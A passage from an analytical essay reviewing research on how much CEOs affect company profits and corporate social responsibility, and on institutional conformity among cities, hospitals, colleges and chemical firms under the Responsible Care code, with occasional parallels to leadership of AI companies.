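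This answers Fitza's original calculation well. If luck is independent from one year to the next, as it was in his simulated data, most of the CEO effect remains. But Quigley and Graffin conceded that they had not accounted for luck that coincides with a CEO's tenure. For example, a new CEO may launch a hit product that a predecessor developed, or inherit a problem, as Mary Barra did at General Motors with the recall over faulty ignition switches.

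Luck raises the measured CEO effect when the measure is based on variance, even if luck averages out to zero across many CEOs and makes good ones look ordinary as often as it makes ordinary ones look good. Suppose one CEO truly adds 2 points to profits and another subtracts 2, so the average squared effect is 4. If each also has an even chance of one point of good luck or one point of bad luck, the possible results are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their average square is 5.

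### Luck that lasts

In his rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) noted that the random numbers in his first study were independent of each other, and argued that chance affects real companies differently. Under more realistic assumptions, he found that, whichever method he used, the effect of CEOs was "almost indistinguishable from the effect of chance".

Suppose a company normally earns a 6% return, whoever runs it. In year 5, just as a new CEO arrives, a rival's factory burns down and the company's return jumps by 8 percentage points. The table compares a windfall that lasts one year with one that halves each year as the rival rebuilds.

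| | First CEO, years 1–4 | Second CEO, years 5–8 | Measured CEO effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall lasts one year | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 14, 6, 6, 6 | 14% |
| Windfall halves each year | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 14, 10, 8, 7 | 49% |

The first result equals the chance baseline of 14%, which is one added dummy variable divided by seven. In the second, the same luck makes the new CEO appear to have raised the average return from 6% to almost 10%. The timing of the fire favored the new CEO, but if such shocks came at random dates, luck that carried over at this rate would still roughly double the baseline.

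Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of dummy variables but not for luck that lasts for years. Standard multilevel modelling does not correct for it either, because it estimates the noise in profits from how much they vary from year to year. When luck lasts, profits vary little within a CEO's tenure and a lot between tenures, so the model attributes some of the luck to the CEO.

Profits persist from year to year. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, found a serial correlation of 0.69 in American companies' operating returns on assets, which means that about 69% of an unusually high or low return carried over to the next year. But a good decision can raise profits for years, so a test that attributes all persistence to luck will deny some CEOs credit they deserve. Profits alone aren't enough to separate the persistence due to luck from the persistence due to good decisions.

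Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, built a multilevel model that allows for persistence. They judged the much larger CEO effects in some recent studies to be spurious, but also found it unwarranted to call the CEO effect nearly indistinguishable from chance.

### Shuffling the CEOs

Berry and Fowler devised a method that accounts for persistence in company results without having to identify its cause. They kept each company's results in their real order but shuffled the order of its CEOs, without splitting any CEO's tenure or changing its length. They repeated the shuffle many times, each time measuring how much of the variation in results the shuffled CEOs "explained". Because the results stay in order, lasting luck and spurious fit inflate the figure for shuffled CEOs as much as for real ones. Real CEOs should explain more only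 if their tenures match real shifts in the company's results.

Suppose a company earned 4%, 4% and then 10%, with one CEO for the first two years and another for the third. The difference between the CEOs' averages explains all of the variation in earnings. The only other order puts the second CEO in year 1 and the first in years 2 and 3. Their averages would then be 4% and 7%, and the difference would explain 25% of the variation. The real order fits better, but at a single company that could easily be luck. If CEOs matter, the real order should tend to fit better across hundreds of companies.

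Berry and Fowler's results for American mayors show how badly the usual statistics can mislead. Differences between mayors accounted for 61% of the variation in employment, and the figure was the same when the mayors' terms were randomly shuffled. Adjusted R-squared, the correction that Quigley and Graffin relied on, was still 52.5% for the shuffled data.

Berry and Fowler tested the effect of CEOs using data from 1970 to 2015 on an average of 395 large American companies a year. Real CEOs explained 13.6% of the variation in return on assets, and shuffled CEOs explained 14.7%. Of the nine outcomes tested, only cash holdings gave a statistically significant result, with real CEOs explaining 16.9% of the variation and shuffled ones 14.8%. This result may be a fluke, because nine independent tests would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time even if CEOs had no influence. Overheads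 came close to significance, while investment, debt and advertising, which CEOs also help decide, showed no detectable effect.

The test can detect large leader effects. It attributed about 24% of the variation in countries' economic growth to national leaders, and 21% of the variation in wins in American professional football to coaches. It is much less able to detect small effects. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, it reliably detected leader effects of 15% in most settings but not effects of 5%, so it could easily miss a CEO effect as small as the one remaining in Fitza's 2014 analysis. The simulations also used noise that was independent from year to year, so the test is probably less able to detect effects in real profits.

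It also assumes that CEOs affect results only during their own tenure. If a CEO's investments paid off under a successor, results would match tenures less closely. Like every measure of the CEO effect, it would also miss the influence of CEOs if they were all equally good.

Boards' tendency to replace CEOs after poor results could also distort the test, but Berry and Fowler found that this tendency was weak. When operating returns were one standard deviation better than usual, the CEO's chance of being replaced the following year fell by only about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 11.4%. In simulations, turnover of this kind barely affected the test.

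### Predicting profits the model has not seen

If a CEO's average reflects one-off luck, it won't help forecast results that weren't used to calculate it. In *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore defined the CEO effect as how much better a model forecasts such results when it has information about the CEO as well as the company. They studied 1,245 companies and 1,779 CEOs over 20 years, mainly with gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Adding information about the CEO did not substantially improve the forecasts. Close to 100 alternative models gave consistent results.

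This is hard to reconcile with a large and stable CEO effect. With the variances Quigley and Graffin estimated, three years of a CEO's results should predict about 12% of the variation in later profits, provided the company's long-run level is known. But there are two reasons for caution. If the company information includes recent profits, it already reflects part of what the current CEO has done. And with only 1.4 CEOs per company, most companies must have had a single CEO throughout, so for them, knowing who the CEO is adds no information beyond knowing the company.

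*Contextualized CEO Effect* instead argues that earlier models had the wrong information about CEOs. Its researchers gave neural networks text about CEOs' biographies and their companies' circumstances, and the R-squared of forecasts on new data rose by 3.54 percentage points. This approach is closer to upper echelons theory than most of this literature, because biographies describe the experience that is supposed to shape a leader's choices. But some of the gain may come from the descriptions of the companies. The text also helped more in heavily regulated industries, where leaders should matter less according to the theory of managerial discretion.

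### Real and fake changes of CEO

If researchers sort CEO changes into good and bad ones by how the company performed afterwards, the good changes will appear to raise performance and the bad ones to lower it, even if CEOs have no effect, because the sorting picks out lucky and unlucky companies. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren et al., 2025) corrects for this with placebos. It assigns fake CEO changes at random to companies whose leadership had not changed, and compares them with real changes at other companies.

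The data covered all Hungarian companies from 1992 to 2022. After this correction, a CEO better than the previous one raised the company's performance by 3%, and a worse one lowered it by 2%. These effects are modest, but they accumulate. Companies grow further apart in productivity as they age, and changes of CEO contributed 30% of that growth in variance over a company's first ten years.

The study assigns operational decisions to the CEO and strategic decisions to the owner. That division makes sense for a hired manager, but it excludes many of the most important decisions made by a founder who both owns and runs the company. Because most companies in any country are small, the 3% figure may also be a poor guide to large corporations.

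### Illness and death

Studies of CEOs who fall ill or die largely avoid the problem of luck coinciding with a CEO's tenure, because illness and death seldom depend on how the company is doing. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A CEO's ten-day stay in hospital reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went to hospital.

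The absences that caused this much damage were much longer than the ten-day hospital stays. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had not been in hospital. The companies were also small and medium-sized, as INSEAD (2020), Bennedsen's business school, noted.

Bennedsen and colleagues checked whether poor results might be making CEOs ill. The effect remained when they looked only at conditions unrelated to stress, or only at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment until business was slow. Companies also did no worse in the period before the CEO went to hospital. The effect was larger in family firms and in companies without a board, which suggests that a CEO's absence matters more where power is concentrated.

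All this is strong evidence that companies need a working CEO, but weaker evidence for upper echelons theory, which requires different CEOs to have different effects. A company could suffer when its CEO falls ill even if any other CEO would have run it the same way.

CEO deaths are more informative because a different person takes over. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) identified 449 CEOs of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. After the sudden deaths, share prices fell by an average of 1% over four days, too little to rule out chance. In an earlier study, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce examined 109 deaths at American companies and found no unusual changes in the companies' performance.

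But individual companies saw large changes in both directions. In a tenth of the sudden deaths, the share price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Profits followed the same pattern: average return on assets fell by only 0.1 points, but the typical size of the change, up or down, was 1.3 points larger than normal. Jenter and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found nothing because the good and bad effects cancelled out.

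Share price reactions varied most for founders. Prices fell by an average of 5.9% when a young founder died and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both high and low ability. They also cite studies of Norwegian and American start-ups in which the entrepreneur's death greatly reduced the company's growth and chances of survival.

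Share prices measure only what investors believe, and investors may share the public's exaggerated faith in leaders, but the price reactions to the CEOs' deaths also predicted how companies later fared. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies whose CEOs had lived, while the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Fragility may explain some of this, since fragile companies would lose more value after any shock and were more likely to fail anyway. It is harder for fragility to explain why companies whose share prices rose later did better than their peers.

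### What survives

These tests leave little support for the idea that CEOs account for 15% or 20% of the variation in large companies' profits. Correcting for spurious fit alone lowers the estimate on Quigley and Graffin's data to 13%, and both that figure and their higher multilevel estimate still include lasting luck. But the evidence from deaths makes an effect of zero implausible, and the methods that found no effect could all have missed a small one.

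Even on Fitza's original figures, it makes a real difference who runs a company, because a small share of the variance can be a lot of money. Returns on assets in Quigley and Graffin's sample averaged 4.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If CEOs account for 4% of the variance, about what Fitza attributed to them in 2014 after removing chance, the standard deviation associated with them is about 1.5 points, a third of the average return. At 13% of the variance, it would be about 2.8 points.

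It is much harder to tell which CEOs are good. Berry and Fowler found that no football coach's first four seasons were good enough to rule out luck, even though coaches clearly matter and their teams play many games a season. *A Random-Effects Model Reveals Strong Positive Sorting in CEO Labor Markets* (2026) shows the same problem in Hungarian data. Estimating the quality of each company and each CEO individually implies that better CEOs tend to work at worse companies, with a correlation of −0.6. A model that estimates only the overall pattern implies that they tend to work at better companies, with a correlation of 0.7. The individual estimates are noisy because CEOs' careers are short and few CEOs change companies.

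Jenter and colleagues' study gives little sign that CEOs' backgrounds explain the differences between them. Age, tenure, founder status and the other CEO and company characteristics it measured together explained only a small fraction of the variation in how share prices reacted to a CEO's death. Investors apparently knew something about these CEOs that their ages and job histories did not reveal.

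## CEOs and corporate social responsibility in 819 American firms

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for its employees, customers, local communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. It is a closer parallel to AI safety than profit is, because a company chooses how much CSR to do, whereas profit also depends on rivals, prices and the economy. The law likewise mostly leaves an AI company to decide how many people work on safety and whether to delay a release after a worrying test. The voluntary safety codes of chemical companies are another close parallel.

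In a 2007 United Nations survey, 71% of companies said that their CEO was in charge of CSR. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, gave this as one reason for using CSR to measure how much CEOs matter. As another reason, they argued that chance affects a company's profits but not its CSR, which results from deliberate decisions. That goes too far for the ratings they used, since an oil spill can lower a company's score whoever runs it, but other CSR activities, such as starting to offer childcare, rarely happen by chance.

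### An estimate of 30%

The main data came from KLD, an investment firm that began rating listed American companies in 1991. KLD counts each company's strengths and concerns in six areas: community, diversity, employee relations, environment, human rights and products. A company's net score is its strengths minus its concerns. Wernicke and colleagues' sample covered 1,199 CEOs at 819 companies from 1993 to 2015, or 6,909 firm-years. As a check, they used Asset4, a Thomson Reuters database with more than 250 indicators, for 380 CEOs at 298 companies from 2004 to 2015.

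They used the CEO in context technique to judge each CEO against inherited conditions, which here were the company's CSR score, profitability and spare resources in the two years before the CEO took over. They also used adjusted R-squared to remove spurious fit.

| Share of variation in CSR scores | KLD | Asset4 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Industry | 4.1% | 12.1% |
| Inherited company conditions | 33.8% | 42.7% |
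| CEO | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Unexplained | 28.4% | 11.9% |

Wernicke and colleagues repeated the analysis on 359 CEO successions that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement, to avoid crediting CEOs with changes the board already wanted. The CEO effect was only slightly lower, at 26.9%. This deals with boards that fire a CEO to change course, but less well with boards that pick a successor for their views, which a retirement gives them plenty of time to do.

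The CEO effect was also larger where CEOs had more discretion. It was 32.7% in industries that give managers a lot of freedom and 27.0% in those that give them little. Similarly, it was 32.9% for CEOs who inherited ample spare resources and 27.0% for those who inherited few. Both differences are in the direction upper echelons theory predicts, but they are small. Either discretion matters less than the theory suggests, or part of the 27% found where CEOs had little discretion has little to do with CEOs.

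The CEO effect was between 26.4% and 28.3% in all six areas, even though the industry share ranged from 2.4% to 17.5% and the company share from 6.1% to 33.1%. A CEO presumably has more say over charitable giving than over human rights in a distant supplier's factory, so a CEO effect that hardly changes between areas may partly reflect the method used to estimate it.

The number of CEOs per company supports the same conclusion. There were 1,199 CEOs at 819 companies, so at least 439 of the companies had only one CEO in the data. Suppose one of these companies scored 2 before its CEO arrived and an average of 5 afterwards, because a large customer had begun to demand better labour standards. Much of the rise would be attributed to the CEO unless the rest of the industry had improved too.

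CEOs explained more of the variation in strengths (26.5%) than in concerns (21.2%). Year and industry together explained only 3.9% of the variation in strengths but 22.8% of the variation in concerns, presumably because a company's line of business largely determines what harm it can do. If AI companies follow the same pattern, their leaders will have more influence on how much safety research they fund than on how much harm their products cause.

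### The same question by other methods

Wernicke and colleagues also applied older methods to the KLD scores, so the CEO effect on CSR can be compared with the CEO effect on profit. The table shows their results beside estimates of the CEO effect on return on assets, which come from Quigley and Graffin for the first two methods and from Keller and colleagues for the third.

| Method | CEO effect on CSR | CEO effect on return on assets |
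|---|---|---|
| Sequential analysis of variance | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| Multilevel modelling | 22.3% | 21.8% |
| CEO in context | 29.8% | About a third |

By every method, CEOs account for about as much of the variation in profit as in CSR, which is surprising if they have more control over CSR. One reason may be that differences between companies last longer in CSR than in profit, which leaves less variation for CEOs to explain. By the sequential method, year, industry and company account for 58.7% of the variation in CSR scores and 33% of the variation in profit. CEOs account for 31% of the remaining variation in CSR and 19% of the remaining variation in profit, so by this measure they matter more for CSR.

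However, CSR scores probably change more slowly than profits, since a company that sets up a recycling programme rarely closes it the next year. This slow change raises the measured CEO effect, just as lasting luck does. Berry and Fowler's method of shuffling the CEOs could show how much of the 30% comes from slow change, but Wernicke and colleagues did not use it.

They did follow CEOs from one company to another, which comes closest to measuring a personal style. The 48 CEOs in their data who had led at least two companies accounted for 6.8% of the variation. When they added the other CEOs of the same companies, the figure rose to 15.3%. *Is ESG a Managerial Style?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach and found a smaller effect. Adding CEOs who had worked at several companies raised the share of variation its model explained from 56.2% to 57.7%. Both studies understate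 the influence of CEOs in general, because their data include years when a company was led by someone who never moved.

At the other extreme, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributed 59% of the variation in CSR scores to CEOs and 23% to companies. They estimated a separate average for every CEO and every company, which makes the split between the two unreliable where a company has had few CEOs.

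Estimates range from under 7% to 59%, and they depend more on the choice of method than on anything in the data. The 30% figure is best read as an upper estimate of what changes when a new CEO takes over, and some of that change would have happened anyway.

### Pressure that every company feels

Wernicke and colleagues saw their result as support for upper echelons theory but not as a refutation of institutional theory. They expected CEOs to matter less where regulation is heavy or professional norms are strong, and they had left out highly regulated industries such as finance. They also noted that all their companies were American. Their data therefore could not show the effects of pressures that vary between countries but not within the United States, which may be why year and industry explained so little.

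Variance decomposition has this problem whichever country is studied, because it only divides up the differences between companies. Suppose customers and investors make every company in an industry adopt the same nine good practices, and each CEO decides freely whether to adopt a tenth. Every company then scores 9 or 10. The CEO effect would be 100%, even though outside pressure caused at least nine tenths of what the companies did.

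Cai and colleagues note that 92% of the large American firms in the S&P 500 index publish a sustainability report every year, up from 20% in 2011. DiMaggio and Powell predicted this kind of convergence, which leaves almost no variation in who publishes a report. A large CEO effect is therefore compatible with strong pressure to conform, because it shows that leaders influence the differences that remain. Researchers have to measure separately how much companies have in common.

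### Which leaders do more

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, tested whether CEOs' political views affect corporate social responsibility (CSR). They measured the views of 249 CEOs by their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. CSR advanced more under liberal CEOs than under conservative ones, and the difference was larger when the CEO had more power. Liberal CEOs also kept up their efforts when the company was doing badly, while conservative CEOs tended to cut back. In an extract published in *Left, Right and CSR* (Business and Management INK, 2013), Chin and colleagues call conservative CEOs "fair weather supporters" of CSR.

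This is more direct evidence for upper echelons theory than any CEO effect, because it connects values that people held before they took charge with what their companies did afterwards. It isn't conclusive, because some later studies found no link between CEOs' politics and CSR. For AI companies, the result about hard times may be the most useful. A safety commitment is easy to keep when a company is comfortably ahead, so a leader's values should be easiest to see when the company has fallen behind.

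The effects of a CEO's values can also vary with circumstances. *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), which covers 751 American CEOs, again links liberal CEOs to more responsible and less irresponsible conduct. But liberal CEOs' social responsibility efforts fell by 18% when the president shared their politics, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the White House affects corporate social responsibility*. Perhaps they felt that the government was now addressing social problems.

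*CEO power and CSR*, a study of American companies from 2000 to 2018, finds that companies with powerful CEOs have lower CSR scores. This fits with Chin and colleagues' results if power lets CEOs do what they want and most CEOs want less CSR than the people around them do.

Other studies have looked at how CEOs live and where they have worked. Davidson (2016) describes an earlier version of the materialism study, in which researchers recorded which CEOs owned expensive cars, boats and homes. CSR scores rose when a frugal CEO replaced a materialistic one and fell when the opposite happened. They also fell when CEOs became more materialistic in office. But materialism explained only about 15% of the CEO effect.

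Cai and colleagues studied CEOs who had worked for a nonprofit organisation or sat on the board of one, and looked at what their companies did as well as their ratings. The same industrial site released about 28% less toxic pollution, weighted by the danger to people nearby, under such a CEO than under one without this background. Companies with such CEOs also filed about 7% more patents for environmental technology.

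But boards may choose these CEOs because they already want more CSR. By 2019, almost 35% of CEOs in the S&P 1500, a broader index, had nonprofit experience, about four times the share two decades earlier. Companies were more likely to appoint one if they already had a CSR committee or if the outgoing CEO had nonprofit experience. Cai and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at CEOs who left because of sudden death, illness or personal reasons. When a company replaced a CEO who had nonprofit experience with one who didn't, its CSR score fell relative to companies where neither the old nor the new CEO had any. The fall was larger where the board had few candidates to choose from, which suggests that the CEOs had some influence of their own.

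Both theories may be right about this trend. If hundreds of boards came to want the same kind of CEO at about the same time, outside pressure probably affected whom they chose. The new CEOs could then have influenced CSR themselves while also making companies more alike.

### What the employees believe

A company's conduct may also reflect the people who work there, a rival explanation to upper echelons theory that Hambrick himself helped to test. In *Red, blue, and purple firms*, Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017) used political donations by employees of Fortune 500 companies to place each company on a scale from liberal to conservative, and found that workforces differed a lot. Hambrick told Penn State that it makes even more sense to speak of red and blue companies than of red and blue states, because a donor's employer predicts which party gets the money much better than the donor's state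 does.

On LSE's business blog, the three researchers said they had compared donations from 1998 to 2012 with three measures of CSR: the KLD rating, the share of women in top management, and health cover for employees' same-sex partners. Companies with liberal workforces tended to do better on all three, even after the researchers allowed for the CEO's politics.

Employees' politics mattered more when CSR was rare in the industry. That fits institutional isomorphism, in which companies adopt a practice once it becomes standard, whatever their staff believe. Employees' politics also mattered more in companies that depend heavily on skilled people, such as information technology firms, which tend to leave more decisions to their employees.

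The last condition was a long-serving CEO. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such CEOs understand their company's outlook better, while new ones often want to make changes. But CEOs may also influence their employees' values. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, followed 823 American companies over 21 years and found that senior executives gradually moved towards their CEO's political views. If other employees do the same, the workforce's values will partly reflect those of a long-serving CEO, and researchers may attribute the CEO's influence to the employees.

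Workforces change slowly, so their influence would mostly appear in the company share of a variance decomposition, which was the largest share in both of Wernicke and colleagues' datasets. AI companies depend on scarce, highly skilled researchers, and founders have led many of these companies for years. Both conditions suggest that employees' views should carry unusual weight there, and that it will be hard to tell the founder's views apart from those of the people who chose to work for that founder.

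### How good the ratings are

Most of this evidence relies on ratings, and the raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six sets of ratings of environmental, social and governance performance, including KLD and the successor to Asset4, for 924 companies. The correlation between any two sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. KLD was one of the two that agreed least with the others.

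Of the disagreement, 56% came from raters measuring the same thing in different ways. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. Another 38% came from covering different topics, and only 6% from giving topics different weights. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which companies that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in the others. If an admired new CEO improves a rater's overall impression of a company, its scores could rise in every category. This might help explain why the CEO effect was so similar across KLD's six areas.

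Raters also depend partly on what companies disclose. Many reporting standards are voluntary and compete with each other, so companies have much freedom over what to report. A CEO who cares about reputation can hire people to write better reports and get a higher score without changing how the company's factories operate, which would be decoupling. Cai and colleagues' pollution and patent data are valuable because good publicity cannot easily change them. Anyone who compares AI companies by their published safety policies also risks mistaking better reporting for better conduct.

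### Founders and races

Wernicke and colleagues' main analysis also left out founders who had led their company from the start, because the technique needs two years of data from before the CEO arrived. This is another important difference between the CEOs they studied and the leaders of AI companies. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky (2011), in *Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?*, offer a little evidence on founders. They found higher KLD scores at companies with Democratic founders than at those with Republican founders, and the same pattern for CEOs and directors.

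The 819 companies were also spread over 49 industries, and few of them were racing to develop the same technology. A food company is unlikely to lose its market by giving more to charity than its rivals, but an AI company that spends an extra three months on testing could lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. This competition might leave AI leaders less free to act on their values than these CEOs were, at least where safety work delays a product. They would have more freedom over safety work that takes little time, such as publishing research or letting outsiders test a model that is already on sale.

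## Conformity among hospitals, colleges and chemical companies

Variance decomposition cannot show how much companies have in common, so researchers who study conformity usually follow a single practice as it spreads through a field and record which organisations adopted it, when and in what form. Organisations also copy each other for good practical reasons, so the useful evidence comes from those that adopted a practice they had little need for, or adopted it mostly on paper.

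### Early and late adopters

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker set the pattern for this research in 1983 with a study of civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935. Reformers wanted to curb corruption by changing how city governments hired and organised their staff. Hardly any city had adopted these reforms in the late nineteenth century, but by the 1930s they were extremely common.

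According to AcaWiki's summary of *Institutional sources of change in the formal structure of organizations*, Tolbert and Zucker compared two groups of cities. The first was 74 cities in three states that required civil service reform by law, where adoption was very widespread early on. The second was 93 cities picked at random from elsewhere, which could decide for themselves. In this second group, large cities and those with many immigrants or illiterate residents seemed to need reform most, and they adopted it first. Later, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities first adopted the reform to solve a problem and later adopted it to look properly run.

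The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is indirect. Once the neediest cities had reformed, the remaining ones may have been fairly similar, so size or immigration would have predicted little about which reformed next. Later cities may also have learned from the early ones that the reform worked almost anywhere. Either explanation would produce the same pattern even if no city cared about legitimacy.

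*Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) used surveys and archives to study what more than 2,700 American hospitals adopted from total quality management, as well as when they adopted it. Total quality management is a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance, and a hospital can choose to use only some of them. Early adopters tailored the methods to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters took the standard package and gained legitimacy from it.

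The effect of the hospitals' connections also changed over time. Westphal and colleagues expected that having many allied hospitals that already used the standard package would lead early adopters to depart from it more and late adopters to keep closer to it. AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?* lists these predictions and reports strong support for the overall framework. The predictions make sense if hospitals first used their contacts to find out what worked, and later to find out what was expected of them.

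They also predicted that conformity would go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. If copying made hospitals less efficient, it would be hard to explain as ordinary learning. But hospitals were not assigned at random to adopt early or late. A badly run hospital might adopt new methods late, make little effort to tailor them, and be inefficient for reasons unrelated to the standard package.

Researchers can also ask organisations why they adopted a practice. Seyfried, Döring and Ansmann did this in *The Sequence of Isomorphism*, using two surveys on quality management, one in higher education and one in health care. Early adopters were more likely to give practical reasons and late adopters institutional ones. This agrees with the hospital study, although early adopters may remember their decisions as better reasoned than they were.

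Together, the three studies make a reasonable case that the reasons for adopting a practice change as it spreads. The date a company adopted a practice, such as an AI safety framework, is therefore useful evidence about its motives. A practice that was useful to early adopters can be mostly for show among later ones.

### Colleges that broke with their field

American liberal arts colleges seemed very likely to conform. Their field was old and had strong professional norms, and it included a few famous colleges that the others could imitate. Under those norms, colleges were supposed to teach subjects such as history, literature and science, and leave training for particular jobs to other institutions.

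Kraatz and Zajac (1996), in *Exploring the limits of the new institutionalism*, followed 631 private liberal arts colleges from 1971 to 1986 and found that many added professional and vocational courses, even though the norms forbade it. Student demand and the local economy and population predicted these changes well. The colleges generally did not copy the most prestigious ones, and their programmes became less alike over the period. Breaking the norms did not reduce enrolment or threaten a college's survival, and often helped.

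This is a serious problem for any version of institutional isomorphism in which organizations always conform, but less of one for DiMaggio and Powell's original argument, which allowed for competition. A small college that loses students soon loses income, so conforming for the sake of appearances would have seriously hurt its finances. Applicants could also see for themselves whether a college offered a degree in the subject they wanted.

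A liberal arts college that starts teaching business becomes less like other liberal arts colleges but more like an ordinary university, so a researcher who included universities in the field might have recorded the same change as convergence. Kraatz and Zajac's finding about performance does not depend on how the field is defined, and it is harder for institutional theorists to explain away than the divergence.

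### The chemical industry writes a code

Unlike applicants to a college, customers of a chemical company rarely see what worries the public. They can test a solvent's purity, but they do not see what the factory released into the river while making it. The industry's own voluntary code is therefore a better test of whether conformity alone can change behaviour when the market does not demand it.

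The code, called Responsible Care, was a response to the collapse of the industry's reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Industry polls showed that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careful company could therefore do little alone to protect its reputation, because an accident at a careless company would damage the reputation of both.

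The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, launched the Responsible Care code in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. The code had ten guiding principles and six sets of rules, which together included more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, emergency planning with local communities, transport, and the safe use of products.

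The rules required certain practices but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could satisfy it by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in the office. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but by the time of the study it had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". American competition law also limits how far rivals can go in punishing one another.

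Institutional theorists had reasons to expect the code to work anyway. Laggards would be embarrassed in front of other chief executives at the association's many meetings, staff would come to see pollution as their responsibility, and companies would learn cheaper ways to reduce it. These are mild forms of coercive, normative and mimetic pressure. Many economists expected the code to fail because a company could benefit from the industry's improved reputation without paying to reduce its own pollution. Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling also predicts failure, so institutional theory supported both sides.

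### Who joined

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemical emissions that American factories have had to report since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of those companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large companies and owned around a third of the plants.

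Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals based on the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant that emitted more than predicted got a positive score, and a company's score was the weighted average of its plants' scores.

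Companies were more likely to be members if they were large, concentrated on chemicals or had well-known names. King and Lenox measured how well known the companies were by asking business students in New York which ones they recognised. The membership pattern fits the idea that companies joined to protect a reputation they shared with the rest of the industry, since the companies most likely to join had the most to lose.

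Members also tended to work in more polluting branches of the industry, and to pollute more than other companies in the same branch. The branch was the stronger predictor of membership. King and Lenox's coefficients imply that a company with average characteristics had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. That chance rose to about 5% if its plants were one standard deviation dirtier than average for their branch, and to about 9% if it worked in branches one standard deviation dirtier than average.

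So the code attracted companies that had reason to fear an accident or a lawsuit, not only the worst-run ones. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them. They admit that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

### What happened to emissions

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and members could truthfully say that they had become much cleaner. But they did not improve faster than companies that had not signed the code, which is the comparison that tests whether it worked.

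On the relative score, members improved by 0.045 less per year than comparable non-members, a statistically significant difference. Over six years, members would have fallen behind by about 0.27, a third of the typical distance between a company and the average (0.8). But the difference could reflect some lasting characteristic of the companies that joined, so King and Lenox also compared each company's improvement as a member with its own improvement as a non-member. This estimate was still negative but no longer significant, and it relied on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the code did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

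Another comparison used total emissions and included the three years before the code. The table shows how much each group's yearly rate of improvement changed after 1990, calculated from King and Lenox's estimates. A figure of +10 would mean that a group that had been cutting emissions by 2% a year was now cutting them by 12%.

| Change in yearly improvement after 1990, in percentage points | Non-members | Members |
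|---|---|---|
| Companies | +10.8 | +1.7 |
| Companies, each compared with itself | +11.9 | +1.1 |
| Plants | +13.1 | +5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with itself | +19.3 | +10.7 |

Non-members' improvement sped up much more than members' in all four rows, and the gap is statistically significant in each, including the two that compare companies or plants with themselves. King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than before. That is a fair reading of the company figures, but the plant figures suggest that members did speed up, though by less than non-members.

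One possible explanation is that campaigners and regulators assumed members were behaving well and focused on other companies, so the code put pressure on nonmembers instead. Another is that members had already made the easy emissions cuts by 1990 and had only expensive ones left. The data cannot rule this out, since three years is a short period for judging how fast a company was improving. The models also explained less than a tenth of the overall variation in improvement, because emissions tend to stay flat for years and then drop when a plant installs new equipment.

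### Shelter for poor performers

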